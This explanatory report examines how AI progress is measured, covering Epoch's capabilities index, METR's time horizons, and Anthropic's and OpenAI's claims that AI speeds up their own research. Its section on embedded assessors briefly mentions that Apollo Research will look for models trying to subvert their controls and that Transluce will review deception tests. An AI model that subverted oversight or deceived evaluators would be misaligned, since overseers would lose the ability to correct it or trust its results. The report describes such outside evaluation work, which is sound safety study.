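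That comparison is partly between different models. When Naam matched the models, the gap was still 33-fold. Part of it may come from the tasks, because benchmark designers normally choose problems they know have a solution, whereas a researcher may ask an agent to fix something that can't be fixed. OpenAI also counts only unaided successes. Even so, a system that succeeds four times out of five only on tasks of up to about 12 minutes is a long way from one that reliably does several days' work by itself. OpenAI didn't promise the latter in its September definition, but the word "intern" could easily suggest it.

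Naam also praised OpenAI for publishing data that made this criticism possible.

### What the embedded assessors may examine

On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced that four outside organizations would work inside it. None of their published assignments covers the intern goal or the success rates. The assignments are about safety:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would detect it.
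- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Its inspection of Anthropic, by contrast, was about the speed of research.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may still tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

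Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week visit starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce controls its report, subject to redactions, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The publication restriction would matter a great deal to anyone later checking a claim about research automation, because a company's most capable research agents may be unreleased.

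In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027 and has promised to report publicly which access requests OpenAI turns down in the meantime.

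## A year's progress measured by outside groups

OpenAI calculated its agents' success rates from tasks that its own staff chose, so nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement or apply it to a rival's models. Two research organizations, Epoch AI and METR, publish measures that cover many companies' models over several years, with enough generations of models to test whether progress has sped up. Epoch combines benchmark scores into a single index. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person.

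### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch links benchmarks of different difficulty because a single benchmark can't distinguish between the strongest models if it is saturated, or between the weakest if it is very hard.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model *m* has a capability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

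$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This formula is nearly the same as the arena's, with a benchmark in place of the rival model. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve, and it is low for a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions.

On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, models with capabilities of 2, 2.5, 3 and 3.5 will score about 50%, 82%, 95% and 99%. Each model is half a unit more capable than the one before, but the gain in score shrinks from 32 percentage points to 4. The index is meant to estimate capability from such scores, so that these three improvements count as equal.

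A program estimates the capabilities and difficulties by finding the values that come closest to reproducing the models' actual scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The gaps are tolerable because different models were tested on some of the same benchmarks. If one model has scores on an old benchmark and a newer one, and another has scores on the newer one and the newest, the benchmark they share links all three. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a rating.

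The fit determines only how far apart the models are, so Epoch AI sets the scale's starting point and the size of a point by fixing the scores of two models. It gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. According to Epoch, a single score therefore means nothing by itself, but a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That depends on the formula being right, because a different curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

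Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe a model. In their data, Anthropic's models did better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test involving images, while Google's tended to do the reverse. Epoch now publishes separate scores for some fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

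### The record of November 2026

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174 on the index. Epoch AI reported that the previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gain equaled a little over four months of progress at that pace.

OpenAI had released Astra in September, six to ten weeks earlier. At the usual pace, the record would have risen only about 1.5 to 2.7 points in that time. It rose two to three times as fast. But companies choose when to release their models, and two releases that happen to fall close together can make progress look sudden, so longer periods are more informative. The yearly rates below are calculated from Epoch's scores.

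| Period | Best model at start | Best model at end | Gain | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | o1 (142.7) | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | 12.4 points | 13 points |
| December 2025 to June 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 7.4 points | 15 points |
| June to November 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | Claude Fable 5.2 (174) | 11.5 points | 27 points |

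By these figures, 2025 was an ordinary year and the pace rose sharply in the second half of 2026. Part of that rise may come from revisions to the index. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds results, so a model's score can change even if the model hasn't. Astra's score was first published as 166 and later revised to 169, and Fable 5.1's rose from 164 to 166 by late October. If revisions account for three of the 11.5 points in the last row, the rate is still about 20 points a year.

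Chance may account for some of the rest. Epoch AI had fitted a trend to the record-setting models up to June 2026, which predicted a score of about 168 for the second week of November, with a 90% prediction range of roughly 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 scored six points above the trend line, at the upper edge of that range. If the trend had not changed, about one new record in twenty would land above the range. Epoch pointed out that AI's help with AI research could be speeding up progress, but that the score is "just one data point". *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, which makes a fluke in one model's results less likely.

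Epoch had also just changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, describes the new method, which gives the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, though their scores differed by only about three points, so a five-point lead is probably real. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average.

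*Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) raises a problem that matters most for the strongest models. Under the index's formula, only an infinitely capable model would score exactly 100%, so the program has to treat a perfect score as slightly lower. Treating it as 99.9% instead of 99% puts the model 1.5 times as far above the benchmark's difficulty. The best models' index scores could depend more on this choice as those models saturate more benchmarks.

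### How METR measures a time horizon

A five-point gain on Epoch's index is hard to picture. METR's time horizon has a more familiar unit, the length of a task. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, while METR times them. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours.
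2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes people.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

If *t* is the human time and *h* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

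where *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With an eight-hour horizon and a *β* of 1, the agent has an 80% chance on two-hour tasks, 50% on eight-hour tasks and 20% on 32-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore two hours, only a quarter of its 50% horizon. Someone who needs reliable work should look at the shorter figure.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 50% horizon of a given length can still succeed every time on some tasks of that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third,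 and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's times come from people who are new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be faster, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do a full day of an experienced employee's work.

### From seven months to three

Time horizons have grown exponentially, so METR describes their pace with a doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also said growth might have sped up in 2024, but the evidence for this came from only a few models.

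METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the estimates in January using more tasks. The last column of the table converts the new doubling times into yearly growth.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

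(METR didn't retest the oldest models, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.)

In both columns, growth is faster when the calculation covers only recent models, which is evidence of acceleration. The differences between the columns show that some of the apparent speed also depends on which tasks METR uses. On the old tasks, the original GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had 138 minutes, a 26-fold difference. On the new tasks, their horizons were 3.5 and 214 minutes, a 61-fold difference. METR considers the new set better but thinks its tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the faster trend is partly a result of the change in tasks.

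The two organizations' measures agree fairly well. When Epoch launched its index, it found that a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, that would be one doubling every 130 days, almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023. But both measures rely heavily on programming and similar technical work, which weakens the confirmation. If developers concentrated on those skills, both measures would rise even if models improved much less at everything else.

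METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time-horizon method to other areas, such as self-driving and computer use, partly with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model's reported time horizon applies only to the tasks METR used to measure it.

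Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly share METR's chart, often to suggest that models may soon replace a large share of office workers. METR rejects that reading because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole rather than with automatic tests.

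### When the test runs out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that the original estimates relied mostly on tasks that took people eight hours or less. The January update raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 have estimated times.

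In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April, to its time horizon measurements. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The top of that interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a difference of 2.7 doublings. That would take about eight months at the fastest rate in the table and about 17 months at the rate since 2019. METR's result therefore shows that the model was very capable at long tasks, but it can't show whether progress had sped up, slowed down or stayed on trend.

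If an agent succeeds at nearly every task up to 16 hours long, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data, and small changes to the curve fitted to the data change that estimate a lot. More attempts at the same tasks wouldn't help much. METR would need longer tasks, which are expensive because a person has to spend days on each one to provide a reliable time.

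In August 2026, the last model on METR's list of results was still Mythos Preview, so METR's time horizon can't be used to confirm or contradict the jump that Epoch's index recorded later in the year.

### Have capabilities accelerated?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested four measures: Epoch's own index, METR's 50% time horizon, a combined index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch used the logarithm of the time horizon, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line.

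Epoch then compared eight kinds of curve:

| Curve | What it implies about pace |
|---|---|
| One straight line | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Can change with the arrival of reasoning models |
| A line that may bend | Can change at a date chosen from the data |
| Four kinds of upward curve | Keeps rising |
| Hyperbola | Rises towards infinity at a definite date |

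Epoch judged each curve by how well it predicted new results, because a flexible curve can fit past results closely and still be useless for prediction. For its own index, it first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve was from the results of the following six months. It then added one more model and repeated the process. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent small updates can make a company seem to be progressing faster than one that releases the same improvements together.

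Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. On those three, the best predictions came from fitting one line to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another to other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best.

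According to Epoch's September update, reasoning models gain about 14 points a year on its index, compared with 6 for other models. Their trend line also started almost five points above the old one when they first appeared in September 2024, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the old pace.

In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that in April 2024 the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. That analysis used older models and looked for a change of pace by date, without sorting the models into two types. The estimates place the speedup in 2024 but differ on its exact date and size.

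If the two-line description is right, progress sped up once and then continued at the faster rate. At the end of 2025, a company could have cited this evidence to claim that models were improving faster than in 2023, but not that they were improving faster every year. But several of the upward curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch couldn't rule out continuing acceleration. The two possibilities give similar forecasts for the next year or two but very different ones for 2030.

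### Is the faster pace temporary, narrow or inflated?

Reasoning models arrived alongside heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power for each answer, and Epoch can't separate these causes. AI's help with research probably doesn't explain the change in 2024, since METR's first trial found that experienced developers were still slower with AI in early 2025.

A burst of progress from reinforcement learning might not last. Developers can easily increase the computing power they use for a technique tenfold when they start with little, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their total. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted for this reason that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. Epoch's index has shown no slowdown up to November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

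Commenters on that post also noticed that METR's 80% horizon, which had previously grown together with the 50% horizon, seemed to have returned to a slower trend after o3. If so, the length of tasks that models could complete half the time was growing faster than the length they could complete reliably. But METR describes the two trends as very similar, and the difference could be noise because there are so few long tasks.

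Epoch's index includes some scores that developers reported themselves, and developers may choose the favorable ones. Epoch adds its own tests and results from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not they are favorable. This reduces selective reporting, but developers can still tune a model to particular benchmarks by training it on problems much like those in the tests.

Tuning distorts the measured pace of progress only when its effect changes over time. If it adds five points to every model's score, the best score still rises by the same amount each year. But if it adds two points one year and six the next, four points of the increase are false progress. Epoch sees some evidence that developers of models anyone can download tune more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the leaders than they are.

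Faulty questions are another problem. In October, Epoch AI reported reviews of eight benchmarks. It verified one, judged three to be flawed and lacked the information to judge the other four. Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a flaw in any one of them, but not the effect of a flaw they share, such as covering only work that a program can grade.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

Epoch warns that the acceleration it found may not apply to tasks whose answers are hard to check. All three measures that showed acceleration focus on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers automatically. Automatic checking makes these subjects convenient for both benchmarks and reinforcement learning, so developers can improve models fastest on the skills that are easiest for outsiders to measure.

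In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organizations than on capabilities.

Epoch's tests on its own staff's work support the first part of that claim, that there is a gap. In October, Hong and colleagues tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. In November, Hong repeated the test with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on Epoch's index, and neither met the standard.

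Hong and colleagues attribute the gap partly to easily graded tasks and training for the test. They say it also arises because benchmark designers often want to separate new models from old ones rather than compare them with people.

It is unclear from scores on FrontierMath and the Remote Labor Index whether the "chasm" is growing, because the two benchmarks use different scales. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose from 31% in January 2026 to 97.6% in September (on the corrected version), while the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which tests open-ended freelance work, rose from about 4% early in the year to 15.8% in July. The gap widened from 27 to about 82 percentage points, but the freelance score improved faster in relative terms, nearly quadrupling while the mathematics score roughly tripled.

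The WeirdML result also complicates the argument, because a program scores that benchmark automatically. If being easy to check were enough to produce acceleration, progress on WeirdML should have accelerated. Epoch suggests the reason may be that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. There was also only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could have gone undetected. If Epoch's explanation is right, what matters is whether a task resembles the training, and some tasks with checkable answers don't.

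### What annual reviews by outsiders add

Broad annual reviews cover more than test scores. Stanford University's AI Index tracks areas such as research, investment, regulation and public opinion. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarizes evidence on what AI can do and the risks it poses. Both mainly compile results from elsewhere, so any figure in them is only as independent as its original source.

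The State of AI Report, which the investor Nathan Benaich has published every year since 2018, also relies partly on companies' own measurements. The October edition, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), cites Anthropic's estimate of how much of the company's research its model leads. To support the view that robotics is close to a breakthrough, it cites the company Skild, whose robot scored 66% on Skild's own measure of success, compared with 9% for a baseline. Benaich discloses that he invests in AI companies, including some in robotics.

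One experiment he cites shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. Researchers gave the model GLM-5.1 better tools, context and feedback on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Its success rate rose from 52.5% to 65.5%, though the model hadn't changed. Epoch's index can't fully separate such gains from improvements in the models, since many of the outside scores it uses come from tests that use different software.

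Benaich's impressions also differ from Epoch's index, which scores Claude Opus 5 at 161.6 and Opus 4.6 at 155.0. He found Opus 4.6 good and Opus 5 "a step back". Opus 5 could be better or worse than Opus 4.6 at the work Benaich does, because a model can improve on most benchmarks and still get worse at one person's tasks.

Unlike most company reviews, the State of AI Report makes predictions and grades them a year later. This gives readers a chance to see its failures, although Benaich grades his own predictions and his October summary mentions only successes. For example, he says DeepSeek-R1 fulfilled the prediction that an open-source model would surpass OpenAI's o1. R1 matched or beat o1 on some individual tests, but it scored 139.7 on Epoch's index and o1 scored 142.7, so the grade depends on which measure he uses. The prediction came true on Epoch's index in July 2025, when a downloadable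 model from Alibaba scored 144.8.

### Access and money

Epoch and METR are outside the companies they measure but still depend on them in some ways. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind Epoch's index, and two of its five authors work there. Epoch describes the index as an independent product to which it has full rights. It has published the code, so others can check whether the method favors Google. The rankings show no obvious bias toward Google, since its Gemini 4 Argon was only tied for third in October 2026.

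Google DeepMind also commissioned a report from Epoch AI on how AI might develop by 2030. The index includes FrontierMath, whose core problems OpenAI paid for and owns. Epoch therefore has financial ties to two of the developers it ranks, though this doesn't show that a company influenced a score.

METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments. It discloses that these companies have also given it model access and free usage, which it relies on for evaluations, research and engineering. A full time-horizon test takes about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks, so free usage is worth a lot to a small organization.

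If a company withdrew its help, METR could still run the same test on a public model as a paying customer, but it couldn't test an unreleased one. METR's policy is to publish a time horizon, whatever the result, once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. But it doesn't test every important model, and it warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable ones. As of August 2026, METR had not published a time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April.

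## Anthropic's claims of faster research and METR's inspection

Epoch and METR usually test models from outside the companies that make them, so they can measure how much better a new model is, but not what made it better or what a company has yet to release. Anthropic has published several figures on how much of its own programming and research Claude does, and in the autumn of 2026 it let METR examine internal data on whether Claude's work was speeding up the company's progress.

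### The forecast that AI would write 90% of code

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy organization, that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (Fortune, 2025). Fortune's photo caption left out the "may", much as news reports had done with Altman's forecast two months earlier.

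Amodei gave a number and a deadline, so his forecast was easier to test than Altman's. But he didn't specify whose code he meant, or whether code in a script that someone runs once and deletes counts as much as code in a finished product.

About six months later, The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Claude's estimates, based on its reading of industry surveys, are weak evidence, but they were so far below 90% that the forecast would have been wrong even if they were off by a lot. Rahul Sonwalkar, who runs the start-up Julius AI, thought 90% was plausible for the parts of websites and apps that users see, but much too high for the software behind them.

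Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, looked at the question more closely a month later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It read the forecast charitably, as a claim about Anthropic's own code. Amodei had told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether Claude was writing 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said it was on many teams, but "not uniformly". Redwood concluded from private conversations with employees and other sources that this was true of only a minority of teams.

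| Which code counts | Share written by AI | Date and source |
|---|---|---|
| All code that companies put into production | 20–25% | September 2025, Claude's estimate for The Information |
| Code merged at Anthropic | about 50% | October 2025, Redwood Research |
| Anthropic's code including one-off scripts | probably closer to 90% than 50% | October 2025, Redwood Research |
| Code merged at Anthropic | over 80% | May 2026, Anthropic |
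| Anthropic's code contributions | over 90% | September 2026, Anthropic |

(To merge code is to add it to the shared code base that colleagues or customers use.)

Redwood interprets "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance that the forecast would come true within six months. This gives it a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 Amodei would have got by saying 50%. A year after the forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged it less harshly. The blogger had expected to laugh at it but decided that Amodei was wrong only in making it sound too simple. For Anthropic's own code, Amodei was right about the direction, but reaching 90% took up to eighteen months, about three times as long as he had allowed.

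Even an accurate figure for the share of code written by AI would show little about productivity. Suppose an engineer writes 100 useful lines a day by hand and has an AI add 900 lines for a dashboard that nobody needs. The AI's share is 90%, but the engineer's useful output hasn't changed. Redwood guessed in 2025 that AI would less than double engineers' productivity at a company where it wrote 90% of the code.

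### The figures in "When AI builds itself"

Anthropic published a much fuller account in June 2026 in the essay *When AI builds itself*. Besides the 80% share of merged code, it reported that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

The essay is inconsistent about the baseline, since its introduction gives the same eightfold increase relative to 2021–2025. Output per engineer was flat until the end of 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and make an eightfold increase more impressive. The word "typical" is also misleading, because the figure is an average over everyone who contributed code. If nine engineers doubled their output and a tenth engineer, running dozens of agents, merged 62 times as much as before, the average increase would be eightfold.

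Anthropic acknowledged that lines of code measure quantity over quality, and wrote that the eightfold figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". It also reported a March 2026 survey in which 130 employees from its research teams estimated how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers overestimate such gains.

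Some of the extra code was for work that people would otherwise never have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because it wouldn't have assigned anyone to make them.

The essay also has evidence about research itself:

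- **Speeding up code.** Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these numbers as speedups of real training.
- **An open research problem.** Claude agents investigated whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.
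- **Choosing the next step.** Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. In a footnote, Anthropic reports that at 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, because both models faced the same moments. Claude acted as the judge, which is a weakness both here and in Anthropic's figure for Claude's success on the most open-ended programming tasks. That figure reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage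 points in six months.

### Why eight times the code isn't eight times the research

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to calculate what an eightfold increase in code implies for research. Kwa presents the result as a personal opinion that others at METR dispute, and says that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

A simple case shows why the increase in research must be smaller. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. If coding became instantaneous, the same work would still take half a week, so no coding tool could more than double that researcher's speed. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic encountered it when people couldn't keep up with reviewing the growing amount of code Claude wrote.

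A researcher with cheap code can do different work, however, such as running experiments that would have taken too long before. Kwa allows for this with a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If *C* is the amount of code, *N* is the amount of everything else, and *β* is the share of time that went into coding before AI, then research output is

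$$Y = C^{\beta} N^{1-\beta}$$

If code increases by a factor *M* and everything else stays the same, output increases by the factor

$$U = M^{\beta} = 8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$$

In other words, producing eight times as much code helps a researcher as much as working 2.8 times as fast at everything without AI. More code brings diminishing returns, so doubling it again, to sixteen times, would raise the uplift only from 2.8 to 4 times.

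The calculation depends on several assumptions:

1. A line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025.
2. Researchers used to spend half their time coding. If the share was 30%, the uplift is only 1.9, and if it was 70%, the uplift is 4.3.
3. AI doesn't help with anything except code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would be 3.2.
4. Researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research.

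The Cobb–Douglas formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work. Kwa tested this with a more general formula, in which a number *σ* describes how easily each can replace the other.

| How easily code replaces other work (*σ*) | Speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not easily (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
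| Easily (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely depends on how well code can replace other work, because two effects almost cancel out. If code is a poor replacement, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster, so an eightfold increase in code requires each hour of coding to produce far more. If code is a good replacement, they spend more time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour is enough.

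The assumption about the value of a line is the weakest. AI tends to write longer code to do the same thing. In METR's first developer trial, the ten developers who completed tasks both with and without AI added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If AI makes code at Anthropic 1.83 times as long, which is Kwa's central estimate, useful code increased by a factor of 4.4 and the uplift falls to 2.1. If nobody would have missed half of that useful code, the uplift is about 1.5.

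Kwa has a good reply to the objection that AI writes longer code. Anthropic's output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a wordier style can't explain much of the later rise. This doesn't answer the objection that some of the code is unneeded, which gets stronger as code becomes easier to produce. People may also write more code because it has become fun. Kwa considers these effects unlikely to push the uplift below 2 and suggests 2.5 as a central estimate. Anthropic could narrow the range by having people rate the usefulness of a random sample of merged code.

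### Redwood's critique of the staff survey

Anthropic first published the survey's fourfold figure in April 2026, in its technical report on Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* mainly complains that nobody outside could tell what the figure meant. It might mean that AI was as useful as having everyone work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking, or as useful as having four times as many staff, which is worth much less because large teams are harder to coordinate. Or it might mean only that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI. As with the speed gains in METR's survey, that last number can be large even if the company isn't getting much more done.

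Redwood guessed that the speedup in the strongest sense was about 1.55 times. It also estimated how a speedup of researchers would affect the progress of AI. Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labor, so if researchers work *L* times as fast with the same computers, algorithmic research goes about *L*^0.55 times as fast. Redwood attributes two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which faster researchers don't affect. The overall speedup is therefore

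$$\tfrac{2}{3} L^{0.55} + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

| Speedup of researchers | Speedup of algorithmic research | Speedup of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 2.8 (Kwa's example) | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 4 (survey median) | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Eight times as much code might therefore mean that AI progresses about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent is a guess, and Redwood considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. That range gives progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast for the survey's fourfold figure.

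Anthropic had claimed in the same report that doubling its overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times the one it observed. If the observed uplift was four, doubling would take an uplift of forty, which by Redwood's formula would make progress more than five times as fast. Anthropic may have been using a different model of research, but it hadn't published one. Redwood asked Anthropic to publish its model or let outsiders review it privately, and suggested that a third party survey the staff.

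Answers to such questions have risen quickly. A forum post by wunan quotes an earlier Anthropic survey in which heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 reported a median uplift of two. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that staff were informally reporting about twelve by autumn 2026. Real gains probably account for some of the rise, but it's impossible to know how much without a fixed definition.

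### What the public and private risk reports said

The question of whether progress had doubled mattered because Anthropic had put that number in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of safety commitments. The policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

- It observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
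- The increase is plausibly due to AI doing research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR reviewed that argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, because it had few respondents, coarse answer options and a framing that could sway respondents. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". And it had considered only full automation, although AI could speed up research dramatically well before that.

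METR still agreed that the risk was very low, mainly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had only Anthropic's evidence. Readers couldn't easily have reached their own conclusion because, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

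In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR later read. There, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

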